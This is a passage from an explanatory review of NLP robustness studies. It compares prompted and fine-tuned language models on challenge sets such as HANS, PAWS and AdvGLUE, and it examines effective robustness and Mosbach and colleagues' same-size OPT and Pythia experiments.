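AdvGLUE consists of items from five tasks, including MNLI, RTE and QQP, that automatic methods altered to mislead models and that people then filtered. GPT-3 averaged 69.3% on the altered items and RoBERTa 51.7%, a gap of 17.6 points. But RoBERTa was the weakest of the three fine-tuned models in the appendix, and GPT-3 led DeBERTa, which scored 62.1%, by only 7.2 points. GPT-3 was far ahead of DeBERTa on film-review sentiment (78.4% against 57.9%) and on RTE (87.7% against 78.9%), but level on MNLI and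 slightly behind on QNLI, a question-answering task.

Contrast Sets are test items that experts edited slightly to change the correct answer, for example by turning a favorable film review into an unfavorable one. They give the cleanest comparisons in the paper, since the two systems started from nearly the same accuracy on two of the three datasets. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2% for BERT and from 94.1% to 93.6% for GPT-3. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, RoBERTa fell by 15.0 points and GPT-3 by 5.5. A lower starting score cannot explain GPT-3's smaller drops here, so this GPT-3 model was more robust than those encoders, though any of the differences between them could be the reason.

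### What differed besides the method

Mosbach and colleagues put the ratio of code-davinci-002's parameters to RoBERTa-large's at 500 (175 billion to 354 million), which assumes that code-davinci-002 is as big as the original GPT-3. On the same assumption, the ratio would be about 1,400 for MRQA, AdvGLUE and BoolQ, where Si and colleagues list RoBERTa at 123 million parameters.

RoBERTa trained on about 24,000 times as many MNLI pairs as GPT-3 had in its prompt. The extra data should help RoBERTa in-domain, but it contains both the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests and exceptions to it. Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap from MNLI, and after they had removed 6.4%, most of their pretrained models scored near chance on HANS. Removing as many pairs at random had no such effect. So the fine-tuned models owed their HANS scores to the exceptions in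 MNLI, whereas GPT-3 must have learned to handle word order during pretraining.

**Architecture and pretraining.** BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, and GPT-3 is a decoder. Pretraining also matters a good deal, even among encoders of the same size. In Tu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored 74.1% on HANS and fine-tuned BERT-base scored 62.5%. The two models share an architecture, but RoBERTa was pretrained on ten times as much text (about 160 gigabytes against 16) and, as Du and colleagues point out, with a different objective. This 11.6-point difference is much larger than the difference between GPT-3 and either encoder in Si and colleagues' HANS comparison.

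OpenAI's models also changed after 2020 through further training, independently of prompting. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did much better than text-davinci-001 on most language tasks. They speculate that training on program code and on instructions contributed, which would fit the jump on PAWS between text-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002.

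Si and colleagues chose the strongest GPT model they could find, but for HANS and PAWS they compared it with encoders from 2018 and 2019, using scores from 2020.

### From "smaller-scale models" to a claim about methods

Si and colleagues worded their conclusion fairly carefully, claiming only that a prompted GPT-3 can be more robust than "smaller-scale" fine-tuned models. The abstract has the same qualification. Among the limitations, they leave open whether the small generalization gap comes from prompting, the training data, the training objective or the architecture. They were less careful in the appendix, where they present the experiments as a way to validate the idea that prompting degrades less because it preserves the pretrained weights, which a comparison between a prompted GPT-3 and a fine-tuned RoBERTa cannot do.

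The broader claim, that in-context learning as a method generalizes better, also appears in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), which found zero-shot and in-context learning more robust than gradient-based learning. Mosbach and colleagues cite both papers as arguing for this claim, which they set out to test at equal model size.

Later tests of prompted models also count against a general rule. Chen and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on 21 datasets, before and after altering the text in 66 ways. It was robust in reading comprehension. With three demonstrations, it scored 68.0 on SQuAD passages after one of the harshest alterations, compared with 57.5 for the best of seven fine-tuned models. But its average performance in natural language inference fell by up to 36%. Adding demonstrations made it less robust in inference and in judging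 whether two sentences match, the two kinds of task that Si and colleagues had tested with HANS and PAWS.

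## 2022: over 350 question-answering models on one chart

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* is the other 2022 study that Mosbach and colleagues cite for the advantage of in-context learning. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues adapted over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, to one question-answering dataset and tested them on 15 others. On one chart, they plotted each model's average out-of-domain score against its in-domain score. Prompted models generally scored higher out of domain than fine-tuned models with the same in-domain score. But the best fine-tuned model did about as well out of domain as the best in-context model, and over ten points better in domain.

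### The models and the test sets

The in-domain dataset is SQuAD, which consists of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a stretch of text from the paragraph. For example, according to one paragraph, Notre Dame's nine student news outlets include three newspapers. The question is how many student newspapers there are, and the answer is "three".

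Eleven of the 15 out-of-domain sets come from the MRQA collection, which Si and colleagues also used. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built the other four for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* by repeating SQuAD's collection procedure on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They ran over 100 existing SQuAD models on the new sets, and the average F1 score fell by 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their own scores fell by at most 3.0 points, so most of the models' loss was avoidable.

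Awadalla and colleagues used two kinds of fine-tuning. In vanilla fine-tuning, a new layer predicts where in the passage the answer starts and ends. In pattern-based fine-tuning, which they call prompt fine-tuning, the model writes out the answer. They trained some models on all of SQuAD and others on 16 to 1,024 examples. For in-context learning, they put one or four SQuAD examples in the prompt, and they ran some models zero-shot. They also tested LoRA and other methods that train few weights, and two training methods that other researchers had designed to make models more robust.

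### Effective robustness

Models that do better in domain usually do better out of domain too, so a high out-of-domain score may only mean that a model is good at the task. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two. They tested 204 image classifiers trained mainly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of its test set. They defined a model's effective robustness as its distance above or below such a prediction:

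ρ(f) = out(f) − β(in(f))

Here in(f) and out(f) are the in-domain and out-of-domain scores of model f, and β(x) is the out-of-domain score to expect from an ordinary model that scores x in domain. To get β, one converts the scores of a group of baseline models to the logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and fits a straight line with slope w and intercept b:

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

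The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The step from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is nearly four times as long as the step from 50% to 55%. Awadalla and colleagues fitted their line to the fully fine-tuned models, so those models have an effective robustness of about zero on average. A prompted model has positive effective robustness if it does better out of domain than expected of a fully fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score.

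Some of the scores that Miller and colleagues list can serve as an example. Take two of their models as the baseline: BiDAF, a network from 2016, which scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon reviews, and BERT-large, which scored 92.7 and 80.8. On the logit scale these pairs become (1.220, 0.249) and (2.541, 1.437). The line through them has

w = (1.437 − 0.249) / (2.541 − 1.220) ≈ 0.90 and b ≈ −0.85.

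A hypothetical prompted model scores 75.0 on SQuAD and 65.0 on Amazon. The logit of 0.75 is 1.099, and 0.90 × 1.099 − 0.85 ≈ 0.14, which converts back to 53.5%. The model's effective robustness is 65.0 − 53.5 = +11.5.

| | SQuAD | Amazon | Predicted for Amazon | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 0 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 0 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 86.0 | −4.3 |
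| Humans | 95.1 | 92.1 | 86.0 | +6.1 |
| Invented prompted model | 75.0 | 65.0 | 53.5 | +11.5 |

A line through two points is crude, but two other models from the same list, with SQuAD scores of 82.8 and 85.9, fall within a point of it. XLNet, the top model on SQuAD in that study, had the same SQuAD score as the humans, so effective robustness ranks XLNet and the humans in the same order as their Amazon scores. The invented model has the highest effective robustness in the table, but it scores 15.8 points lower than BERT-large on Amazon.

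### Where each method fell

Most differences among the models did not affect robustness. Encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models all lay on the same line after vanilla fine-tuning on SQuAD. Models trained with LoRA or similar methods were no more robust than models with all their weights fine-tuned, and neither were those trained with the two methods meant to improve robustness.

How the model learned the task did matter. In-context and zero-shot models lay well above the line. Few-shot pattern-based fine-tuning fell between them and the fully fine-tuned models, while few-shot vanilla fine-tuning stayed close to the line. So few-shot fine-tuning preserved some of the advantage if the model kept its word-prediction layer.

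Two decoder-only models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, were more robust than the other models after few-shot pattern-based fine-tuning. When the researchers raised the number of training examples from 16 to 1,024, the GPT models improved on SQuAD but their effective robustness fell. This is the study's most controlled evidence that fine-tuning reduces robustness, because it compares each model with itself. Awadalla and colleagues attribute the drop to models becoming overspecialized as they train on more data from one source.

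Some of the 15 datasets differ from the average pattern. On the new Wikipedia questions, every model scored almost as well as on SQuAD, so no method could stand out much. On SearchQA, which pairs Jeopardy! questions with Google search results, in-context and zero-shot models were less robust than fine-tuned ones, except for the large GPT-J and OPT-175B. On DROP, fine-tuned models' scores rose quickly only after their SQuAD scores passed about 70, so a straight line fits the data poorly.

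### When the measure favors a weaker model

Awadalla and colleagues define a robust model as one that performs consistently in and out of domain. Their chart supports their conclusion about prompting in that sense, but it doesn't show that prompting gives better answers on new data. At the top of the chart, fine-tuning and in-context learning scored about the same out of domain, while fine-tuning scored more than 10 points higher in domain. The best in-context model had higher effective robustness only because it did worse on SQuAD.

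Taori and colleagues intend the measure to rate a model that drops from 80% to 75% under a shift as more robust than one that drops from 90% to 76%, even though the first is a point less accurate on the shifted data. That can make sense for a researcher looking for techniques to combine with a better model.

Effective robustness can also fall without a loss of accuracy out of domain. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT models of five sizes on single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and tested them on full reviews (IMDb). The larger models were more accurate on SST-2 but no better on IMDb, apparently because none had learned to handle longer texts. The larger models therefore had lower effective robustness.

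The decline of the GPT models between 16 and 1,024 examples could have a similar cause. A model might score 60 on SQuAD and 50 on Amazon after training on a few examples, and 80 and 65 after training on many. By the line in the example above, its effective robustness would drop from about +12 to about +5, even though it gained 15 points out of domain. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in image classifiers in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. Models pretrained on large datasets reached their highest effective robustness partway through fine-tuning. On ImageNetV2, it had vanished by the end, even though accuracy had risen both in and out of domain.

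The prompted models' position matters mainly because they would overtake every fine-tuned model out of domain if someone could raise their SQuAD scores while keeping them on their own, higher trend line. Awadalla and colleagues suggest this as future work. It is uncertain whether the higher line continues that far. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness high as in-domain accuracy rose, and none worked.

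Taori and colleagues paired effective robustness with a second measure, relative robustness, because effective robustness can rise even when a change is harmful. Relative robustness is a model's out-of-domain score with the change minus its out-of-domain score without it. On a test with video frames, image classifiers trained to resist deliberate tampering were more consistent but less accurate, with an average effective robustness of +6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) found that techniques for image models with little training data often fail to improve both measures at once. A size-matched comparison of fine-tuning and in-context learning is close to a test of relative robustness, since it measures the difference between one model's out-of-domain scores under the two methods.

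### SQuAD as the only in-domain test

Another problem is that the horizontal axis shows SQuAD score. The fully fine-tuned models had trained on all of SQuAD, while the in-context models had seen at most four examples from it. A fine-tuned model's score therefore partly reflects what it learned about the dataset's conventions, such as typical answer length. A prompted model may read equally well and still score lower on SQuAD. The line then predicts too low a score for it on other datasets, so it appears robust even if it does no better there than a fine-tuned model that reads equally well.

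Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this effect with image models in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos. The YFCC models looked more robust when the in-domain test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was drawn from YFCC. When Shi and colleagues predicted the out-of-domain score from both in-domain scores, the differences mostly disappeared. Average effective robustness fell from +6.0 points to 0.0 for models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, and from +2.6 to +0.8 for the YFCC models.

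Shi and colleagues left language models to future work, and their correction is hard to apply to large pretrained models because it requires knowing what each model trained on. Their explanation could still plausibly account for part of the gap on the question-answering chart. The method also assumes that in-domain and out-of-domain scores rise together, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant input features can reverse that relationship.

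### Size, examples and training length

Even if one accepts the measure, the chart does not isolate the effect of the method. The in-context models had one or four demonstrations, while the smallest fine-tuning runs used 16 examples. Passages in the prompts were also cut to 100 tokens in each demonstration and 200 for the passage being asked about, so the answer could be missing from the text. Truncation probably hurt the prompted models most on datasets with long passages and may have contributed to their poor results on SearchQA. This suggests that the chart understates how well prompting can work out of domain.

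Training length could have helped or hurt the fine-tuned models. Full fine-tuning lasted two passes over SQuAD, or five for decoder-only models, and few-shot fine-tuning usually lasted ten passes. Longer training made RoBERTa much less reliant on word overlap in Bandel and colleagues' experiments, so it might have helped the fully fine-tuned models here too. The image classifiers that lost their robustness late in fine-tuning suggest the opposite effect.

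Random variation is a smaller concern. The results for each fully fine-tuned model come from a single run, as do the one-shot and four-shot results for OPT-175B. The other few-shot and in-context results come from three random draws of examples. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large six times with different data orders and starting weights, its average effective robustness hardly changed.

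The advantage of prompting also varies by task. Liu and colleagues compared models at equal in-domain accuracy on natural language inference and sentiment. Pattern-based fine-tuning of BERT-base was more robust on average than vanilla fine-tuning, but only up to about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. Zero-shot models, including text-davinci-001, which is far larger than BERT, were no more robust than the trend for pattern-based fine-tuning, and sometimes less. On the question-answering chart, zero-shot models had been clearly ahead. Liu and colleagues did not test in-context learning.

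Size is the hardest difference to set aside. Awadalla and colleagues concluded that it does not determine robustness, but they based this on fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, chosen to keep architecture and pretraining data the same within each family. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, less than 1% of OPT-175B. Liu and colleagues also found no effect of size on average robustness in question answering or inference, but their largest model was BERT-large, with 340 million parameters. Neither result covers models as large as the biggest prompted ones.

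Model size may have affected the few-shot results. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo stood out, and they were the only models in that part of the study with more than a billion parameters. Awadalla and colleagues could not tell whether size or architecture was responsible, and they suggest testing other models above a billion parameters. They also note that models with better zero-shot abilities seem to generalize better after few-shot fine-tuning. If that pattern continues at larger sizes, the few-shot fine-tuned models on the chart were too small to show what the method can do. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned decoder-only models with up to 30 billion parameters, about twenty times the size of GPT-2 XL.

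## 2023: the same OPT models, the same 16 examples

Mosbach and colleagues adapted seven OPT models by fine-tuning and by in-context learning, using sixteen labelled examples each time, and compared the two versions of each model on HANS and PAWS-QQP. At equal size, in-context learning was never significantly more accurate out of domain. Fine-tuning was 8 to 12 points more accurate on HANS at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the two methods were about equal at 30 billion. They were also about equal below 3 billion, but only because neither did much better than guessing.

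### Why OPT, and not GPT-3 or BERT

The models have 125 million, 350 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 30 billion parameters, and they share pretraining data. The 30-billion-parameter model was the largest that the team could run on its eight graphics processors, and OPT-175B was too big. Mosbach and colleagues expect the trends to hold for larger models but acknowledge that they could not check this.

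They left out GPT-3 because OpenAI offered fine-tuning only as an online service and did not explain how it worked. The service might have updated every weight, or only a small number of added ones, as LoRA does. Comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning on GPT-3 would have kept the model the same, but the fine-tuning method would have been unknown.

Mosbach and colleagues ruled out encoder-only models such as BERT because they cannot do in-context learning well. T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder, was a possible compromise, but only later variants such as Flan-T5 respond well to instructions, and those had extra supervised training on instructions. If Flan-T5 did well on HANS, it would be hard to tell whether the adaptation method or the extra training was responsible. The researchers therefore used decoder-only models trained solely on word prediction.

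These choices make the comparison clean but narrow. The best fine-tuned models on HANS include encoders such as DeBERTa, which scored 98% on the lexical overlap part after training on all of MNLI. A study of OPT with 16 examples cannot show how a prompted decoder compares with a model like that.

### Sixteen examples, used in two ways

For each run, Mosbach and colleagues drew sixteen examples at random from MNLI, RTE or QQP, eight for each label. They used ten data seeds, which gave each method ten runs per model size and dataset, or seventy per dataset across all sizes. They tested out-of-domain generalization on the lexical overlap part of HANS for models given MNLI or RTE examples, and on PAWS-QQP for models given QQP examples. They measured in-domain accuracy on each dataset's validation set, but used only 1,000 random pairs from QQP's because it is very large.

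They skipped the other two parts of HANS because preliminary experiments had shown similar trends there. GPT-3's results give some reason for caution about skipping them, since it scored 92% on the lexical overlap part but only 65% on the constituent part in Si and colleagues' tests.

Fine-tuning used the minimal pattern (the two sentences and a question mark) and ran for forty weight updates, one for each pass over the sixteen examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, rose to 0.00001 over the first four updates and then stayed there. With the AdamW optimizer, one update typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so a whole run shifts a given weight by roughly 0.0004 at most.

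Forty updates is very little training, and Mosbach's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Analyzing Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Language Models*, suggests that this could hurt the results. He fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 examples from SciTail, an inference dataset about science. After three passes over the data, 25 runs averaged 69.8% with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. After 71 passes, they averaged 87.5% with a standard deviation of 0.9. He concluded that fine-tuning on small datasets is unstable mostly because it usually stops after too few updates, not because the datasets are small. Those BERT models had to learn a new classification layer from scratch, which pattern-based fine-tuning avoids, so the OPT models may have needed fewer updates. If forty was still too few, the comparison understates what fine-tuning can do.

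**In-context learning.** The prompted models got sixteen demonstrations in a wordier pattern that Brown and colleagues had used for GPT-3. One MNLI demonstration looks like this:

```
Met my first girlfriend that way. question: I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. Yes or No? answer: No
```

The test item follows in the same format, without the answer.

The two methods thus start from the same weights and use the same number of examples, but the text they are given differs. Fine-tuning also produces a series of checkpoints to choose from, while in-context learning produces none. In the results below, Mosbach and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the in-domain validation set. This selection requires many more labelled examples than the sixteen in the training set.

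The two methods also differ in how much computation each answer takes. Sixteen RTE examples take up roughly 1,000 tokens, about half of OPT's context window. A prompted model has to process all of them for every test item, even when the item is a pair of HANS sentences with fewer than 20 tokens in total. A fine-tuned model processes only the item and the question mark, but training it takes additional computation beforehand.

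### How the significance test works

Ten runs of the same method can give quite different accuracies, so a difference between two averages may be luck. Mosbach and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which compares the difference with the variation between runs:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

m₁ and m₂ are the two methods' average accuracies over ten runs each, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's version does not assume that both methods vary equally. This suits the data, because the accuracy of a prompted model stuck at chance hardly varies, while a fine-tuned model of the same size may do well in some runs and fail in others. A difference counted as significant if the p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would come up less than 5% of the time if the two methods were equally accurate on average.

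They ran this test for every combination of a prompted size and a fine-tuned size, 49 tests per dataset, and do not report a correction for multiple testing. One or two isolated significant results would therefore mean little.

### Accuracy on HANS

Mosbach and colleagues published the difference between the methods for all 49 combinations, as well as the average accuracy of the prompted 30-billion-parameter model, which was 60.5% on HANS with RTE examples and 56.7% with MNLI examples. The approximate accuracies of all the other models can be calculated from these figures by addition and subtraction. The table shows the published differences, in percentage points, and the reconstructed accuracies, which could be off by about a point.

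| OPT model | RTE examples: in-context | RTE examples: fine-tuned | Difference | MNLI examples: in-context | MNLI examples: fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 350M | 50% | 51% | +1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1.3B | 50% | 52% | +2 | 50% | 52% | +1 |
| 2.7B | 50% | 53% | +3 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 6.7B | 50% | 62% | +12 | 51% | 60% | +9 |
| 13B | 53% | 64% | +11 | 53% | 61% | +8 |
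| 30B | 61% | 59% | −2 | 57% | 57% | 0 |

In-context learning did not do significantly better in any of these same-size comparisons. For RTE, Mosbach and colleagues write that fine-tuning was at least as good at every size and in some cases significantly better. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model's two-point lead is not statistically significant.

Chance on HANS is 50%, so the accuracies in this table matter more than the differences. Fine-tuning gets clearly above chance somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, with either source of examples, and in-context learning does so between 13 and 30 billion. A fine-tuned OPT model therefore needs about a fifth as many parameters as a prompted one to score clearly above chance.

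Whether each method works at a given model size accounts for nearly all of the differences between them. Up to 2.7 billion parameters neither method works, so they tie. At 6.7 and 13 billion only fine-tuning works, so it wins by about ten points. At 30 billion both work, and they tie again. The ties at 50% on the four smallest models show only that both methods failed, not that they generalize equally well.

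It also means that the study has only one model size at which in-context learning and fine-tuning both have some success, and that size is at the limit of what the team could run. Between 13 and 30 billion parameters, in-context learning gains about seven points with RTE examples and four with MNLI examples, while fine-tuning loses about five and four. Two model sizes are far too few for a forecast, but if these trends continued, in-context learning would be ahead at 175 billion parameters. The drop in fine-tuning may also be due to how the team chose checkpoints. When Mosbach and colleagues picked them by their HANS scores instead, accuracy with MNLI examples no longer fell at 30 billion. Even so, the results do not support the stronger claim in the paper's introduction that fine-tuning keeps improving as models get larger.

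None of the fine-tuned models is accurate enough to be useful for labeling sentence pairs. The best average in the table is 64%, on a test where guessing gets 50% and people get about 76%. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models can generalize well out of domain, which is true relative to the prompted models and to the fine-tuned models' own in-domain accuracy.

### Failing in the same way

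The prompted models with up to 6.7 billion parameters average almost exactly 50%, most likely because they gave the same answer to almost every HANS item, whatever the demonstrations. Ten different sets of demonstrations would normally make the scores vary a little, but the published differences for the five smallest prompted models are identical to the nearest percentage point with RTE examples, and nearly identical with MNLI examples.

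The models that scored at chance on HANS might have followed the word-overlap shortcut, or they might have preferred one of the label words. The second explanation is more plausible for the smallest models, because they also did no better than the majority baseline on RTE. The prompted 6.7-billion-parameter model scored about 62% on RTE, nine points above the baseline, so it must have used both label words there. Its chance-level score on HANS therefore looks more like a result of the shortcut.

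Mosbach and colleagues report only overall accuracy on HANS, which does not show whether the prompted models merely leaned towards Yes. If they did, a simple correction might have fixed some of them, and fine-tuning might deserve less credit. Calibration, for example, estimates a model's built-in preference for each label word and adjusts the probabilities to cancel it. Mosbach and colleagues left out calibration and other refinements, such as having the model write out its reasoning before it answers. They argue that most such techniques can also be applied to a fine-tuned model, and so should help both methods. They did not test this, and it is doubtful for calibration in particular. Training on eight examples of each label already pushes a fine-tuned model away from a fixed answer, so it probably has less to gain from calibration.

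### How much a tie at 30 billion parameters shows

The 30-billion-parameter model, prompted with MNLI examples, averaged 56.7% on HANS over ten runs. Its best run reached 72.3%, but only four runs generalized well. A single score on 10,000 items should be accurate to within about a point, so nearly all of the difference between runs must come from the choice of the sixteen demonstrations.

These figures give a rough estimate of the comparison's precision. If the six poor runs scored 50%, the four good ones must have averaged about 67%, for a standard deviation of about 9 points across all ten. If the fine-tuned runs varied as much, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two methods would be about ±8 points. The published difference of 0 would then be compatible with a real advantage of several points for either method. RTE examples gave steadier results, averaging 60.5%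 with a best run of 65.4%, so the comparison is probably more precise there.

The lack of a significant difference is evidence against prompting generalizing much better, because a 15-point advantage like the one Si and colleagues found on question answering would very likely have shown up. But it cannot show that the two methods are equally good.

### Getting the 2022 result by changing the sizes

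The same experiment can also produce the opposite conclusion. The next table compares the prompted 30-billion-parameter model with fine-tuned models of every size, again as fine-tuning minus in-context learning on HANS:

| Fine-tuned model | 125M | 350M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE examples | −11 | −9 | −8 | −8 | +2 | +3 | −2 |
| MNLI examples | −7 | −7 | −5 | −6 | +3 | +4 | 0 |

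The fine-tuned 350-million-parameter model, which is about as big as RoBERTa-large, scores 7 to 9 points below the prompted model. With RTE examples, it also drops by about seven points between RTE and HANS, while the prompted model drops by about one (from 61.7% to 60.5%). A researcher who could fine-tune only this small model might easily conclude that fine-tuning damages generalization, as the two 2022 studies had suggested. Mosbach and colleagues make the same point about their 125- and 350-million-parameter models.

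Fine-tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter model removes the disadvantage, even though this model is less than a quarter of the size of the prompted one. Unequal sizes can also unfairly favor fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model beats the prompted 125-million-parameter one by 14 points with RTE examples and by 11 with MNLI examples. With the same seven models and sixteen RTE examples, fine-tuning's lead over prompting ranges from −11 to +14 points, depending on which two sizes are compared.

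This shows that a difference in size is enough to produce the 2022 pattern, but size may not have been the reason for it, because the fine-tuned and prompted models of 2022 also differed in training data, architecture and pretraining. Si and colleagues' RoBERTa did about as well as GPT-3 on HANS, whereas the 350-million-parameter OPT model, fine-tuned on sixteen examples, performed at chance.

### Accuracy on MNLI and RTE

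A method might do well on HANS at the cost of accuracy on the original task, so the next table gives in-domain results for the same checkpoints. They are reconstructed in the same way, this time from the prompted 30-billion-parameter model's averages of 61.7% on RTE and 71.4% on MNLI. The majority baselines are 52.7% for RTE and 51.2% for MNLI.

| OPT model | RTE: in-context | RTE: fine-tuned | Difference | MNLI: in-context | MNLI: fine-tuned | Difference |
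|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 53% | 56% | +3 | 53% | 60% | +7 |
| 350M | 53% | 58% | +5 | 55% | 62% | +7 |
| 1.3B | 53% | 61% | +8 | 63% | 66% | +3 |
| 2.7B | 56% | 64% | +8 | 59% | 67% | +8 |
| 6.7B | 62% | 63% | +1 | 66% | 65% | −1 |
| 13B | 62% | 62% | 0 | 73% | 70% | −3 |
| 30B | 62% | 63% | +1 | 71% | 65% | −6 |

Fine-tuning scores higher than in-context learning in domain for the four smallest models. From 6.7 billion parameters up, the two methods are level on RTE, and in-context learning scores higher on MNLI, by six points at 30 billion. These figures probably overstate fine-tuning's performance slightly, because each checkpoint was chosen and scored on the same validation set.

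The RTE results at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters are the most informative in the study because both methods start from nearly the same in-domain accuracy, 62% or 63%. The earlier comparisons of generalization gaps were weaker because one method usually started from a much lower score. On HANS, the fine-tuned models stay at 62% and 64%, while the prompted ones fall to 50% and 53%. So at these sizes, the same model generalized much better after fine-tuning than with a prompt. One would expect the opposite if leaving the pretrained weights unchanged protected a model against shortcuts.

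The MNLI results show the same pattern, though less clearly. At 6.7 billion parameters and above, accuracy drops by roughly 15 to 20 points from MNLI to HANS with in-context learning, and by fewer than 10 with fine-tuning. At 13 billion parameters, the prompted model has the highest MNLI score in the table, 73%, but only 53% on HANS. The gap for in-context learning was small only for the largest model with RTE examples and for small models whose accuracy was already low, whereas the 2022 studies had described small gaps as typical of prompting.

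These tables don't fully support the claim in Mosbach and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning outperformed in-context learning at 30 billion parameters both in domain and out of domain. Mosbach repeats the claim in his dissertation. With checkpoints chosen on in-domain accuracy, the differences at that size are +1 in domain and −2 out of domain for RTE, and −6 and 0 for MNLI. Choosing checkpoints by HANS score makes the out-of-domain part of the claim true, but in-context learning is then ahead in domain on both datasets. The more cautious wording in the abstract, that the two approaches generalize similarly, fits the 30-billion-parameter results better.

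### Paraphrases: both methods fail

The study was also meant to cover paraphrase identification, but OPT learned very little of the task by either method. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model averaged 42.0% on QQP and 49.8% on PAWS-QQP. Always answering with the more common label would have scored 63.2% and 71.8%. Even the model's best run on QQP scored 63.1%, just below that baseline. GPT-3 had scored 83.5% and 73.7% in Si and colleagues' experiments, also with sixteen demonstrations.

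Fine-tuning did no better in this respect. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models (seven sizes with ten data seeds each) beat the majority baseline on QQP, and larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones. Mosbach and colleagues used the checkpoints with the highest PAWS-QQP scores for this count, so somewhat more models might have beaten the baseline if the checkpoints had been chosen by QQP score.

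The baseline is hard for these models to match because every set of sixteen examples had eight duplicates and eight non-duplicates, so the models couldn't learn from the examples that non-duplicates are more common in the test data. A model that guesses each label half the time scores 50% on any two-way test, which is 22 points below the baseline on PAWS-QQP. MNLI (without its neutral pairs), RTE and HANS are nearly balanced, so their baselines are close to 50%. The balanced examples don't explain a score of 42% on QQP, however, because that is lower than guessing would achieve.

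The apparently reversed label words, with No for "duplicate", could help explain that. One of the two QQP patterns asks whether both questions ask the same thing, and with these labels the right answer for duplicates would be No. A model that follows the pattern's wording would tend to give the wrong answer unless it learned the reversed labels from the demonstrations. This explanation fails if the reversal is only a mistake in the write-up.

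Mosbach and colleagues' simpler explanation is that OPT-30B is too small. Si and colleagues' results offer some support, since text-curie-001 (6.7 billion parameters) also did worse than a coin flip on QQP, while text-davinci-001 (175 billion) did much better. If size is the reason, the task would need a model several times larger than the largest one Mosbach and colleagues tested.

Mosbach and colleagues therefore set QQP aside and did most of their further analysis on MNLI and RTE. The study began with two tasks and two challenge sets, but its evidence on generalization comes only from natural language inference and one part of one challenge set. Neither method taught OPT to recognize paraphrases, so it remains unclear how much of GPT-3's 34-point lead over RoBERTa on PAWS, the largest difference of 2022, came from size. Mosbach and colleagues warn that other test sets might lead to different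 conclusions.

### The repeat on Pythia

The results could also be a peculiarity of OPT, so Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment on Pythia, a family of decoder-only models from the research group EleutherAI. They used five sizes between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. All Pythia models saw the same pretraining text in the same order. The number of examples, the patterns and the rule for choosing checkpoints were as before. These are the same-size differences, in percentage points:

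| Pythia model | RTE (in-domain) | HANS (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|
| 410M | +5 | +2 |
| 1.4B | +4 | +5 |
| 2.8B | −1 | 0 |
| 6.9B | +1 | +8 |
| 12B | −2 | +6 |

Fine-tuning beat in-context learning on HANS at four of the five sizes and tied with it at the fifth. Mosbach and colleagues report that the advantage was significant for most sizes. For the two largest models, the methods are within two points of each other on RTE, but fine-tuning is 6 to 8 points better on HANS. That advantage is smaller than the 11 or 12 points for OPT models of similar size, but it means the most informative OPT result also holds in a second family with different pretraining data.

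Prompted models gained little from size on HANS. The 12-billion-parameter model did no better than the 2.8-billion-parameter one, and both were only about five points ahead of the smallest. Fine-tuned models improved by about nine points from the smallest to the largest. Because size helps prompting so little here, the 2022 result is harder to reproduce with Pythia. The prompted 12-billion-parameter model beats the fine-tuned 410-million-parameter model by only 3 points, against 11 for the most lopsided OPT comparison.

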